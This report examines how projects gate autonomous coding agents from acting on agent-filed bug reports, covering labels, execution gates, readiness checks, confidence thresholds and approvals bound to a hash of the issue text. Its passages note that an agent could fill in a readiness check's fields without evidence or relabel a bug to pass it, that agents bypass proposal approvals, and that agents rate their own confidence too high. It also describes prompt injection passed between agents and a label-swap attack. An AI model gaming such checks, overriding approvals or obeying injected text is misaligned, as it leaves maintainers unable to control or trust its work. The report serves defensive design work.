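# Keeping autonomous coding agents from acting on their own bug reports: labels, execution gates and human approval

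## How an agent's bug report can start another agent's work

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task, edits a project's code, runs its tests and proposes a finished change with little or no supervision. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a file search or a test run. A surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task complete. They estimate that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting platform, had adopted coding agents to some extent in 2025.

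*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that the share with AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the reports with AI involvement come from people who ran into a bug themselves and used AI to diagnose it or write it up, but increasingly the AI finds the bug, usually by reading source code.

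Agents file these reports in the same trackers from which coding agents take their tasks, so one agent's unconfirmed bug report can become another agent's task. Unless the project requires some condition to be met first, called a gate, an agent can start changing the code before anyone has read the report. Projects disagree about where to put the gate and who or what should operate it.

### Issues, labels, workflows and tokens

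Most of the published designs run on GitHub, so its terms are useful to know. A repository holds a project's code and has a tracker for bugs and other work. Each entry in the tracker is called an issue and has a title, a description and a thread of comments. A label is a tag on an issue. New repositories come with default labels, including `bug`, `duplicate` and `wontfix`, and according to GitHub's *Managing labels*, anyone with triage access can apply them. An assignee is the person or, more recently, the agent responsible for an issue. A pull request is a proposed code change that reviewers can examine before it merges into the main code.

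A workflow is an automated job that starts on an event, a schedule or a command. It acts under a token, a credential that determines what the job may do and whose name the platform records next to the action. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in public preview, puts an AI agent inside such a job. A developer writes instructions in plain English, and the agent follows them with a token that is read-only by default. To make a change, the agent submits a request, known as a safe output, and a separate job carries it out if the developer's configuration allows it. Even without a list of permitted outputs, a workflow can open one issue per run, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

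### From a finding to a merged change

GitHub's *ResearchPlanAssignOps*, a guide to one way of chaining agents together, follows an agent called go-fan through a two-day cycle. Every weekday, go-fan starts on a schedule, picks one of the outside code libraries the project depends on, compares the project's use of it with recommended practice, and posts its findings. On a Monday, it might conclude without any human involvement that the project is making poor use of a library called cobra.

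In the afternoon, a developer reads the findings and types `/plan` underneath. A second agent then splits the findings into three issues, each with an objective, the files to change and criteria for completion. The developer assigns two of the issues to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. The third stays in the tracker untouched.

GitHub sends Copilot the issue's title, description and any comments that exist when the issue is assigned. Copilot doesn't see later comments on the issue, so it would miss a colleague's comment ten minutes afterwards saying "this isn't actually a bug". Copilot edits the code on its own, opens a pull request and asks for a review. On Tuesday the developer reads the two pull requests, requests any changes, and merges them.

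Go-fan mostly suggests improvements, but bug reports can start another agent's work in the same way. CI Doctor, one of the agents in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), investigates failed automated runs and opens issues with a diagnosis. By January 2026, its work had led to 13 pull requests, nine of which had been merged. Some systems also test whether a reported bug exists before acting on it. *Phoenix* (2026), a research system for resolving issues, has an optional stage that writes a small test meant to demonstrate the bug by failing on the unchanged code. If the later fix fails the project's tests, the system retries at most twice and labels the issue `ai:failed` if the tests still fail.

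One or two lines of configuration can remove the developer from the middle of this path. If a workflow that files issues includes the setting `assignees: copilot`, every issue it files is assigned to Copilot from the start. Alternatively, a second workflow can assign Copilot to any unassigned issue that receives a label such as `plan`. GitHub's duplicate-code detector uses the first method. According to GitHub Next's *ResearchPlanAssign Strategy*, it runs once a day, files up to three issues about repeated code and assigns them directly to Copilot because such fixes are "typically straightforward".

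| Step | Who or what decides with go-fan | Who or what decides with the duplicate-code detector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the search | A schedule | A schedule |
| Concluding that something is wrong | The agent | The agent |
| Filing issues | A developer, by typing `/plan` | The agent, up to three per run |
| Giving an issue to Copilot | A developer, issue by issue | A setting that someone wrote in advance |
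| Writing the change | Copilot | Copilot |
| Merging | A developer | A developer |

Chains of this kind already produce working code. Another of GitHub's agents, Discussion Task Miner, scans discussion threads for tasks that people might otherwise forget. In one case that GitHub traced in full, it turned a discussion into an issue, and Copilot turned the issue into a pull request. Of the 105 pull requests that began this way, 60 had been merged by January 2026.

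### Arming an issue

The two columns of the table differ most in the fourth row, the step this report calls arming. Arming an issue makes it eligible for a coding agent to start work on without further permission. A filed issue is only a claim about the code, which people can read, dispute or ignore, until arming turns it into an instruction. Merging comes later and concerns the finished change, after the agent has run. With go-fan, filing, arming and merging are separate acts, hours or a day apart, while the duplicate-code detector files and arms an issue in one act.

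Adding a label to an issue is probably the simplest way to start an agent on it. Google's *Jules now listens to GitHub issues* (2025) introduced this method for the company's coding agent, which begins work when a user adds the label `jules`. The name of this trigger label leaves little doubt about its effect, but other trigger labels are easier to misread. GitHub's *LabelOps* distinguishes labels that work as one-off commands, which the system removes after use, from labels that describe a lasting state of the issue. A workflow can start on either kind, and one of the guide's examples starts whenever an issue receives the label `bug`, `critical` or `security`. The agent in that example only posts a comment. If a project attached a coding agent to the same trigger, anyone sorting the tracker could start it by accident, which is presumably why the guide recommends specific names and opt-in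 labels such as `automation-enabled`.

Copilot's users are most familiar with starting its work by assigning it an issue. In GitHub's introductory guide to the coding agent, a person writes the issue and then assigns it, and the guide says "this is where you'll be most involved". A program can now write and assign the issue instead. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* describes one safe output that assigns Copilot to an existing issue and another that opens a new Copilot session directly. Both need a more powerful token than the one workflows receive by default.

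A direct command makes an issue eligible for agent work and starts the agent at the same time. GitHub's *Command Triggers* lets a project define commands such as `/my-bot`, which people type into an issue or a comment.

With polling, a program checks the tracker at intervals and takes any issue that qualifies, without anyone handing it over. OpenAI's Symphony works this way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, it watches a task board such as Linear, gives each open task to an agent with its own workspace, and restarts agents that crash or stall. OpenAI describes the underlying idea as a rule that an agent should pick up and complete any open task. Under that rule, an issue can start an agent's work as soon as it is opened, unless someone gives it a status that the program skips.

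GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that Copilot can run whenever a new issue appears, so filing an issue can be enough to start the agent. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* adds that, by default, these automations ignore events from users who lack write access to the repository. That restriction may not stop an agent that files its issues under the token of someone who has write access.

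Agents can also set other agents to work. Issue Monster, from the same *Meet the Workflows* series, assigns issues to Copilot one at a time. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) added a feature that lets agents propose labels and assignments for a person to accept, but changes that the agent rates as high-confidence go through immediately. The company calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the proposal and make the change.

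### Where a gate can stand, and what it is for

A gate can stand at any of four points: filing, arming, execution or merge.

A gate at filing limits what an agent may put into the tracker. Agentic Workflows can cap the number of issues filed per run and drop any whose title nearly matches that of an existing issue. A gate at arming limits who or what may add the trigger label or assign the agent. The safe-output settings include a list of blocked label patterns for this purpose, and the job that applies labels rejects any requested label that matches one.

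An execution gate applies when the coding agent is about to start. It is useful even if a project already controls arming, because the issue or the code may change between arming and execution. GitHub has added a small example to Agentic Workflows, a setting that stops a workflow before its agent runs if a chosen test is currently failing. A merge gate applies to the finished pull request and usually means review by a person. When a Copilot automation opens a pull request, for example, GitHub attributes it to the user who created the automation, and that user can't approve it. Software can also operate this gate. The list of safe outputs now includes an experimental one that merges pull requests after they pass set policies.

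Gates are meant to prevent four kinds of failure.

The most obvious risk is that an agent acts on a false report. GitHub's guide to the go-fan pattern says research agents may produce false positives, and a coding agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may well change code that worked.

Reports and fixes can also form a loop. Since August 2026, a comment on a pull request can start an automation that files follow-up issues (GitHub, 2026). If a program writes the comment and a second automation starts Copilot on every new issue, each fix can create the next task with no person involved.

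Hostile text can also pass from one agent to the next. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. If an outsider writes such text in a discussion thread and a filing agent copies it into an issue, the coding agent receives it as part of its task, from an account that the project trusts.

The last failure is work the maintainers didn't want. The report is accurate and the fix may be sound, but they had other priorities or had chosen to leave the code as it was. The computing cost is modest, since Agentic Workflows cap a single run at $10 of AI use by default. Reviewers' time is harder to cap. GitHub doesn't say why 45 of Discussion Task Miner's 105 pull requests had not merged, but someone presumably had to look at many of them.

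A gate can stop only some of these problems, depending on where it sits. A reviewer at the merge gate can reject a bad fix, but by then the agent has spent its budget and read any hostile text. Limiting how many reports agents can file slows a loop but doesn't show whether a given report is true.

### Four positions

One position is that a person should decide whether to start each task an agent files, as the developer does in the go-fan cycle. A second is to use a readiness check, an automated test of whether an issue contains enough information or evidence to work on. A third is to let agent-filed tasks run and review the finished pull request. The fourth is to restrict permissions, so that the agent that files an issue has no token that can trigger work on it.

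Some projects combine them. In the main repository of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a program applies the label `ready-for-dev` to a bug report about a minute after the report gets its type label, provided it includes steps to reproduce the bug, a screenshot or video of it, and a checklist for verifying the fix. OpenHands' *Issue Triage and the ready-for-dev Gate* also requires every pull request to link to an issue with that label and to have a description that opens with a short note written by a human.

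## The case for a person starting every task that an agent files

OpenHands has a program decide when a bug report is ready for work. The first reason to have a person decide instead is that much more can go wrong when an agent starts work than when it files an issue.

An agent that files an issue only adds text to a tracker. If the report is mistaken, a maintainer closes it and the code is unchanged. Starting a coding agent costs money, often the project's own. Teams that install Aixgo Code, an open-source coding agent, supply their own language model key and pay for what the agent uses. The agent may also run on a machine that holds valuable credentials. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) lists cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services among the things such a machine can hold. If a key leaks during the run, rejecting the pull request afterwards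 doesn't undo the leak.

Choosing which tasks to start also sets the project's priorities. An agent may find fifty real defects in a codebase whose maintainers have time to review only five fixes, so somebody has to choose the five. A person who files an issue has already judged the problem worth reporting, but an agent running on a schedule may file one without any human judgement, so the decision to start work may be the first that a human makes about it.

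A person's decision to start a task may be the last human involvement for a while. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a sample platform that lets organisations host their own coding agents. A user submits a task, the agent works on it without human interaction, and the result is a pull request. AWS calls this "fire and forget". On a platform like that, nobody is there to correct the agent midway if it misunderstands the problem.

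It also usually takes less effort to catch a mistake before the work starts. Agents write most of the code for zmNinjaNg, an app for viewing security cameras, and its maintainer gave up reading every change because it became impractical early on. According to zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model*, the maintainer instead approves a design of about half a page before agents build a feature, since a wrong direction is easier to spot there than in the thousand lines of code that would follow. The project took in 2,313 commits over eight months and reverted fourteen. The low number of reverts isn't due to the approvals alone, because automated tests and reviewing agents also check the work, and a bad change repaired by a later commit wouldn't count as a revert.

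The weakest part of the argument is the claim that filing takes little effort, because maintainers still have to deal with what agents file. The *Governance AI policy* of webpack, a widely used tool for packaging JavaScript, calls for a human in the loop for issues and security reports as well as for code, because of the effort needed to process contributions. *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a post on the software company Modular's forum, argues that projects should add friction because AI has reduced the effort of submitting work far more than the effort of reviewing it. mitchellh (2026), the maintainer of the terminal program Ghostty, estimated that bad contributions had grown at least tenfold. Ghostty now takes AI-generated contributions from outsiders only for issues that the maintainers have already accepted. That rule puts a human decision before the code, as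 this position recommends, but a project whose agents file many issues would need a separate limit on filing.

### Designs that wait for a person

In Aixgo Code, a person starts the agent by adding the label `ax:go` to an issue or by typing a command addressed to a bot. Either way, the program first checks that the person has write access to the repository. It ignores commands that don't begin a line, so quoting a colleague's go-ahead doesn't start a second run. The bot sets all the later labels, which show whether the issue is waiting, in progress, under review, finished, or blocked because the agent needs help. The agent can't merge its own work, because Aixgo's developers left a merge function out of the code that communicates with GitHub. Their instructions assume that a person also writes the issue, but the label would presumably work just as well on one that an agent filed.

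ProPR, another self-hosted system, also waits for a trigger label, then updates the issue's labels to show processing, waiting, and success or failure. Each label that names a model starts a separate job, so someone who adds three of them will pay for three attempts at the same issue.

A stricter proposal in AWS's sample project would let agents start on an issue only after an administrator adds an `approved` label. A workflow would stop other people with triage access from adding it. If that workflow removes the label only after someone adds it, an agent triggered by the label may already be running. It would be safer for the workflow that starts the agent to check who added the label and stop unless that person is an administrator.

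The rule was not yet in force at the end of May 2026. The contributor scottschreckengaust explained in *docs*, an issue about the project's instructions for agents, that the decision record containing the rule was still in an unmerged pull request. The contributor also pointed out that a new agent that read only the project's main instruction file would learn where to find design decisions, but not that it needed an administrator's approval before starting. AWS's *Contributing*, the project's contributor guide as it stood that month, includes a request that people open an issue before writing code, but does not mention waiting for an administrator.

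GitHub's research-plan-assign pattern, which go-fan follows, puts a person between the phases. The developer who types `/plan` under go-fan's findings can shape the tasks before they are created by adding an instruction, such as to focus on the quick wins. The planning agent then creates at most five issues, groups them under one tracking issue and labels them `ai-generated`. In GitHub's sample configuration, these issues expire after two days, so suggestions that nobody takes up don't accumulate in the tracker.

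GitHub's guide suggests the pattern when the scope is unclear until an agent has done the analysis, when some findings may lead nowhere, or when people need to set priorities. For narrow, self-contained tasks, however, it suggests simpler arrangements, including assigning issues straight to Copilot. Someone who wants a person to start every task would reject that exception, because a narrow task can still rest on a false report.

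### A label scheme from proposal to closure

A project could combine these designs into a state machine with five states: proposed, approved, in progress, in review and closed. Each issue is in one state at a time, and only certain people or programs can move it to another.

| Change of state | Who may make it | If someone edits the issue's text |
|---|---|---|
| New issue → proposed | Any person or agent with permission to file | Nothing happens, since nobody has approved the text yet |
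| Proposed → approved | An administrator or another named person, never an agent | The approver reads the latest version, and the system records which version that was |
| Approved → proposed | A workflow, or any maintainer | An edit to the title or description triggers this change and cancels the approval |
| Approved → in progress | The program that runs the coding agent | The program compares the text with the approved version and refuses to start if they differ |
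| In progress → in review | The same program, once the agent has opened a pull request | The agent keeps working from the approved text, and the pull request mentions the edit |
| In progress → proposed | The same program if the agent fails, or any maintainer | A retry needs a new approval, based on the latest text |
| In review → in progress | A reviewer with write access who requests changes | The agent works from the approved text and the reviewer's request |
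| In review → closed | A maintainer, by merging or rejecting the change | The maintainer judges the change against the approved text |
| Proposed or approved → closed | A maintainer, or a timer | The issue stays closed |

Agents can start work on an issue only after it moves from proposed to approved, and no agent can make that change. This also prevents a loop in which fixes lead to new reports and those reports trigger more fixes. An agent that notices a second bug while fixing the first can file it, but the new issue stays proposed until a person approves it.

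GitHub doesn't stop an issue from carrying both `proposed` and `approved`, so a workflow has to remove the old label whenever it adds a new one. The program that runs the coding agent should also treat an issue with contradictory labels as unapproved.

Many tasks fail for ordinary reasons such as a network fault, so returning failed tasks to the "proposed" status may seem severe. A project could allow a fixed number of retries under the original approval, as Phoenix does with its limit of two. Without a limit, one approval could cover any number of attempts.

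### What the approver should see

An approver who sees only a title and a confident description can't easily tell whether the bug is real, because agents write convincing descriptions of bugs that don't exist. The most useful addition is evidence, such as a test that fails because of the bug, or steps to reproduce it and the version of the code where it appeared.

The approver should also know where the report came from, ideally including which agent wrote it, what started that agent and what it had read. The account name on the issue may not show that an agent wrote it, since an agent can file under a person's token. A report based on the project's own failing tests deserves less suspicion than one based on a stranger's comment, which could contain a prompt injection.

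Scope means what the coding agent is allowed to change and how anyone will know it has finished. The planning agent in GitHub's pattern already writes this into each issue. In Facility, an open-source system for managing coding agents, a person sends out an agent, reads the plan it writes, and approves or refuses the plan. This shows the approver much more clearly what the agent intends to do, but an agent has to run before anyone can approve anything, so the project pays for some work on reports it then turns down.

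Likely cost is harder to show, because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a fix will take. ProPR's planning tool displays an estimate before it generates a plan, and the system later posts the actual cost on the pull request. A project could compare the two figures over time to learn how far to trust the estimates.

GitHub already makes some of this information available by letting agents attach a rationale and a confidence level to a label or assignment they propose. People may not read either before approving the proposal.

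### Binding the approval to what the person read

A label records that someone approved an issue, but not which version of it. Suppose an agent reports that a cache returns old data, and an administrator approves the issue on Friday. Over the weekend, someone edits the description to also request a change to the login code. The coding agent that starts on Monday will treat that request as part of the approved task.

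Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it already affects pull requests. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's security scanner, gives the example of a project that runs outsiders' code only after a reviewer adds the label `safe to test`. The job runs again whenever the pull request changes, and the label stays on, so an attacker can submit harmless code, wait for the label and then replace the code. The job also fetches the newest version of the branch, so a quick attacker can swap the code after the label is added but before the job starts. GitHub recommends running the job only at the moment someone adds the label, and fetching one exact commit, which nobody can alter.

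The text of an issue has no commit identifier, so a project has to create an equivalent. The obvious choice is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if any character changes. When a person approves an issue, the system would store the hash of the title, the description and any comments that the approver chose to include. The coding agent could then start only if all of the following hold:

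- the hash of the current text equals the stored hash
- the approval has not expired
- no earlier run has used the approval

According to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, Agentic Workflows can already do something similar for an agent's own instructions. With one setting turned on, any change to a workflow's text invalidates its stored hash. GitHub's one-off command labels are also a precedent for making each approval work only once, because someone has to add the label again for a second run.

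If the text has changed since it was approved, the system can either stop or carry on with the old version. GitHub Security Lab describes a deployment tool that stops with a warning if someone adds a commit after the command to deploy. Anthropic's *Claude Code Action*, which runs the company's coding agent on GitHub, instead carries on with the issue's title as it stood when the run was triggered. Anthropic applies the same cutoff to comments, so that nobody can add an instruction by editing one later. This protects an approval only if the approval itself starts the run, because otherwise the agent accepts any edits made between the approval and the start of the run.

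An agent that carries on with the old text avoids malicious additions but also misses a colleague's correction that the bug isn't real. Stopping gives that colleague a chance to be heard, but anyone who can change the text could then hold up the work. A sensible compromise would be to cancel the approval when someone edits the title or description, and to notify the approver of new comments without adding them to the agent's task. Copilot doesn't work this way at present, because it can receive comments that arrived after a person decided to approve the work.

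GitHub's *Triggers* describes two settings that partly address the problem. One locks an issue while a workflow runs, but doesn't prevent edits made before the run starts. The other, `manual-approval`, holds a workflow until a person approves that particular run, which can greatly shorten the time between approval and the start of the run.

An approval should arguably be tied to a version of the code too, since a bug report is a claim about a particular version. But the code in a busy repository may change many times a day, and cancelling every approval after each change would make the scheme unusable. It would be more practical to store the commit with the approval and check again for the bug just before the agent starts.

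### People as the bottleneck

The main objection to having a person start every task is that agents, which can work around the clock, would sit idle overnight while a queue built up. The person who faces the queue in the morning may then approve everything in it just to clear it. GitHub acknowledges that its research-plan-assign pattern is slower than direct execution because developers have to review the findings and the issues.

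GitHub has already made one human approval optional because it caused delays. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so tests and other automated jobs on Copilot's pull requests wait until a person clicks a button. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledged that this wait delayed test results, and it gave administrators a setting to skip the approval despite the security risk. This approval comes after the agent has written its code, but a team that finds the wait too long would probably feel the same about waiting for a person to start each task.

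Defenders of having a person start each task can reply that people are already a bottleneck when they review pull requests before merging. Reading an issue takes less time than reviewing a pull request, so declining a bad task early saves reviewers time. For example, someone could have declined the issue behind each of Discussion Task Miner's unmerged pull requests. The time saved depends on how often agents' reports are wrong, and the argument doesn't apply to projects that merge changes automatically.

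Sorting can reduce the load further. For each new issue, GitHub's triage agent searches the codebase and other issues, then labels the issue and posts a comment so a maintainer can understand it faster. But the approver may come to depend on the sorting. If the triage agent marks a serious bug as minor, nobody may look at it for weeks.

Projects can also slow agents to a pace that people can keep up with. Agentic Workflows can skip a scheduled run while, say, three or more pull requests of a given kind are still open. Another of GitHub's agents, jsweep, cleans up one JavaScript file a day and reports nothing if it finds no changes worth making.

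Batching has a longer history. Renovate, a bot that updates the outside libraries a project depends on, opens a pull request for each update by default. Projects that find this too noisy can have Renovate list updates on a dashboard and wait for a person to tick the ones they want. They can require this approval for all updates or only for certain packages or types of update. Another checkbox creates all the waiting pull requests at once.

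Bulk approval works for library updates because they're so alike. Bug reports may have nothing in common, and a person who approves twenty of them with one click hasn't read them. Grouping reports by cause makes more sense. The three issues in the go-fan example come from one set of findings about one library, so a developer who has read the findings can judge all three.

Finally, a project can exempt some kinds of work. zmNinjaNg's maintainer doesn't require a design, or even an issue, for a fix as minor as a typo. The Rust programming language's repository required approval for Renovate's updates while contributors were still adjusting the tool's settings. Turbo87 explained in *renovate* (2026) that in June 2026 the repository dropped this requirement for updates to GitHub Actions, which had been working well, and kept it for everything else. Renovate itself exempts fixes for known vulnerabilities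 from approval, but copying that rule for agents' bug reports would be risky because an agent can call any finding a vulnerability, and so can someone who has tricked the agent with a prompt injection.

Exemptions mean that a person no longer starts every task. Someone has instead approved a category of tasks in advance, much as a developer did by writing the setting that sends the duplicate-code detector's issues straight to Copilot. The Rust contributors, however, had watched Renovate handle the exempted category with approval before they let it run without approval.

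## The case for automated readiness checks

A readiness check also approves work in advance, but based on the quality of each report instead of the type of task. The argument is that a vague issue makes a coding agent's pull request more likely to do something the issue's author didn't want. When that happens, according to *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025), the agent has searched the codebase, executed commands and run tests for nothing, and a reviewer has read a large change only to reject it. GitHub recommends that issues for Copilot describe the problem clearly, hint at which files to change and explain how to check the result. A program can test for much of this within a minute of an issue being filed, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

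A readiness check also shortens the queue of reports that a person has to review each morning. A program can apply the same standard to forty new reports overnight, and if thirty pass, the person has time to read the other ten properly. Supporters of these checks can argue that human attention is scarce and should go to the doubtful cases, even if a program judges reports no better than an attentive person does.

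### How OpenHands' check works

OpenHands runs its check in two repositories. The main one holds the app, the command-line tool and the browser interface, and the other holds the software development kit (SDK).

An issue first needs a type label, either `bug` or `enhancement`. In the main repository, the web form for new issues adds this label immediately. An agent that files from the command line may skip the form, leaving the issue with no labels. According to OpenHands, a bot usually adds a type label within about an hour, but if it abstains, the issue waits for a person to add one.

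Once the issue has a type, a program splits the issue's text into sections only at headings that begin with `###`, the format that the web form produces. If an agent writes `##` instead, the program treats every section as empty, and the issue never becomes ready. The agent gets no message explaining why.

The program then looks for evidence. For a bug in the main repository, the steps to reproduce must mention one of three supported ways to run the software, such as `npm run`. The "Actual Behavior" section must contain a screenshot or video, and "Acceptance Criteria" must contain at least one checklist item. In the SDK's repository, "Actual Behavior" must instead contain a command or code snippet that mentions `python`, `pytest`, `uv` or `pip`. An enhancement needs only a description of the desired behaviour and a checklist item, since there is no bug to reproduce.

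An issue that meets the criteria gets the label `ready-for-dev`, and one that fails simply stays without it.

Suppose an agent files two bug reports in the main repository. In the first, it reports that a half-written message disappears when the user switches conversations. In the second, it reports that one set of changes is lost when two processes save settings at the same moment, and it includes a test that demonstrates the problem.

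| Section of the issue | Lost message | Lost settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to Reproduce | "Start the app with `npm run dev`, type a message, switch conversations and return": passes | "Run `pytest tests/test_settings.py`": fails, because this isn't one of the supported ways to run the app |
| Actual Behavior | A screenshot of an empty message box: passes | The test's output as text: fails, because there is no image or video |
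| Acceptance Criteria | `- [ ] The message is still there on return`: passes | `- [ ] Both changes are saved`: passes |
| Result | Gets `ready-for-dev` | Doesn't get `ready-for-dev` |

The report that fails the check has the stronger evidence, because anyone can run its test, whereas an empty message box looks the same whether or not someone had typed in it. The report about settings would pass in the SDK's repository if the agent put the `pytest` command under "Actual Behavior". OpenHands presumably asks for screenshots in the main repository because many bugs there are visible on screen, but that rule works badly for bugs that aren't.

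OpenHands enforces the label only when someone opens a pull request in the main repository. The pull request must link to a ready issue of the same type, so a bug fix must link to an issue labelled `bug`. A bug fix also needs a screenshot, video or terminal recording from before and after the change. A coding agent can therefore write an entire fix for an issue that isn't ready before OpenHands checks the label. To avoid this wasted work, a project would have to make its agents check for the label before they start.

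### Sorting by the agent's confidence

GitHub instead finds doubtful cases by having the agent rate its own confidence. Under GitHub's July 2026 controls, an agent can propose changing an issue's labels, assignments, type or fields, or closing the issue. It gives a reason for each change and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. Changes rated below a threshold wait in a panel on the issue, where a person can accept or decline them one at a time or all at once. Searching for `has:suggestions` finds every issue with changes waiting.

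Administrators set the threshold by choosing one of four levels, which GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes:

- **Full control** holds every change for review.
- **Cautious**, the default, applies only high-confidence changes.
- **Balanced** applies routine, clear-cut changes and holds anything ambiguous.
- **Full automation** applies everything except changes that the agent flags as uncertain.

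These controls can determine whether an agent's bug report becomes a task, because they also cover assigning issues to coding agents. At the default level, a triage agent that is highly confident an issue suits Copilot can assign it, and Copilot can start before anyone has looked at the issue. A project can tell the triage agent to hold all assignments for review and still let it apply labels by itself, but this relies on the agent following the instruction. GitHub acknowledges that its servers don't enforce approvals, so only limiting the agent's permissions would prevent it from assigning issues directly.

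### Checks that run code

A program can also run the software to see whether the bug appears. Phoenix, a research system, starts when an issue receives the label `ai:ready`. One agent plans the fix. In an optional stage, a second agent, the Reproducer, tries to write a failing test from the issue's text, a summary of the plan and extracts from the relevant files. If it succeeds, the coding agent has a specific test to make pass, and the project can refuse to count the issue as resolved until that test passes.

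If the Reproducer can't produce a failing test after a limited number of attempts, *Phoenix* skips the stage and the coding agent starts anyway. Its developers chose this so that issues that are hard to test could still reach the coding agent. The stage therefore isn't a gate, because a report of a nonexistent bug gets through as easily as a report of a real bug that is hard to test.

Phoenix also discards some of the evidence in a good report. Before passing an issue to any model, the system cuts the text to 1,500 characters, replaces code blocks with one-line summaries and removes error traces, because long traces had caused a firewall to reject its requests to the language model. If a report contained a runnable snippet of the kind OpenHands wants for its SDK, the Reproducer would probably receive only a one-line summary of it.

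Phoenix's developers tested it on 24 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from past issues in Python projects. The Reproducer never had to skip a task, and 18 of the fixes passed the benchmark's tests. But the projects' developers had already fixed these issues and written tests for them, so the bugs were known to be real and testable.

A separate trial on 42 open issues shows that existing tests can miss changes that don't fix the reported problem. The developers judged that none of Phoenix's changes broke anything that had worked before, though they assessed the Java projects by reading the code. But about half of the changes put generic code into files that Phoenix had invented, typically `src/core/config.py`, and left the reported problem unfixed. A test that reproduced the problem would have caught these changes because it would still have failed.

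GitHub's agentic autofix reruns a scanner instead of writing a new test. It works on code scanning alerts, which the scanner raises when it finds code that looks like a security flaw. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), someone first assigns an alert to Copilot, on the website or through a program. Copilot explores the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the scanner, CodeQL, to check whether the alert is gone. It revises the fix if necessary, then opens a draft pull request that lists the steps it took to validate the change. The process typically takes two to four minutes.

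In September GitHub extended the feature to code quality findings. Users can assign up to 25 of them in one action, according to GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026). The feature was generally available by 20 October, according to Smith's *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover* (2026).

Scanner alerts suit this treatment because the fixed set of rules that raised an alert can also show whether it has gone. However, Copilot reruns only CodeQL's standard queries, so it can't confirm fixes for alerts from a project's custom queries or the extended security set, according to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools.

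The rerun also can't show that the original alert was correct. If the alert was false, Copilot can make it disappear by rewriting code that was already safe.

GitHub gives less weight to findings that come from an AI model alone. *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (15 October 2026) announced a scanner for languages that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as PHP. The scanner marks its findings as AI-generated, and they can't block a merge.

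### Why a complete report can still be wrong

The main objection to OpenHands' check is that it detects evidence without verifying it. The script reads the issue's text and labels. It can find an embedded image but can't determine whether the image shows the bug, and it would accept a screenshot from an old version of the software. It can also look for the word `pytest`, but it doesn't run the test.

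The agent that files an issue also writes the text that the script checks. OpenHands provides the script so that contributors can test a draft before filing it, and an agent can use it to revise a report until it passes. This improves the tracker if the agent gathers the missing evidence, but it might fill in the missing fields without that evidence. It could also present the bug as an enhancement, and an issue with that type label doesn't need a screenshot or steps to reproduce the problem.

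GitHub's controls have a similar weakness, because the agent that proposes a change also rates it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of whether a coding task would succeed with the actual results. In one of its examples, the estimate was 72% before the coding agent had written any code and 78% partway through. The three models in the study succeeded on 22%, 27% and 35% of tasks. Newer models have replaced them, and predicting whether a fix will work is different from judging whether an issue is ready, so the gap may be a different size in issue triage.

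An agent's confidence ratings can still be useful when they are too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident under all three methods it tested, but that their ratings helped to rank cases by how likely they were to succeed. The ratings had to be adjusted against real results before they could be used as probabilities.

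A ranking is enough for deciding which issues to read first, but GitHub's "high" threshold has to mean that a suggestion is reliable enough to act on without review. A project could check this by using the "Full control" level for a few weeks and counting how many high-confidence suggestions people decline. If they decline one assignment in five, about a fifth of the tasks that start automatically at the default level would be unwanted. The count is only useful if reviewers judge each suggestion instead of clicking "Accept all".

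### Reproduction as a gate

Supporters of readiness checks can answer much of this by requiring a test that runs. An agent can describe an imaginary bug convincingly, but to write a test that fails on the project's real code, it has to find behavior that differs from what the test expects.

Tests of this kind also help with the repair. When the system in *ReProAgent* (2026) used them to give feedback on attempted fixes, it repaired 120 issues on SWE-bench Lite instead of 99, and 226 on SWE-bench Verified instead of 194. Agents don't always write such tests unprompted. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), agents with a fixed sequence of steps wrote one for every task, but agents that chose their own steps sometimes went straight to the fix.

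A failing test doesn't always confirm the reported bug, since a script with a misspelled file name fails too. Agentless, an earlier repair system, keeps a test script only if it fails on the unrepaired code. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that this check doesn't show that the script fails because of the reported bug.

*AgentBug-Smith* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The test must fail in the way the issue describes, must use the project's real code instead of a simplified stand-in, and must pass once the bug is fixed. The system has the developers' fix when it writes the test, but a new bug report has no fix yet. A readiness check can therefore apply the first two requirements but can't apply the third until the coding agent has finished.

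Writing the test before the fix matters. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) studied the checks that agents make while repairing code and found that 46% of the apparently positive results gave no information about the reported bug. Of the checks that failed on the original code and passed on the agent's fix, 26.9% also failed on the developers' own fix, because they tested details of the agent's solution. The method in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reduces this problem by writing a first test before any attempt at a fix, and a project would get the same order by requiring a test with each bug report.

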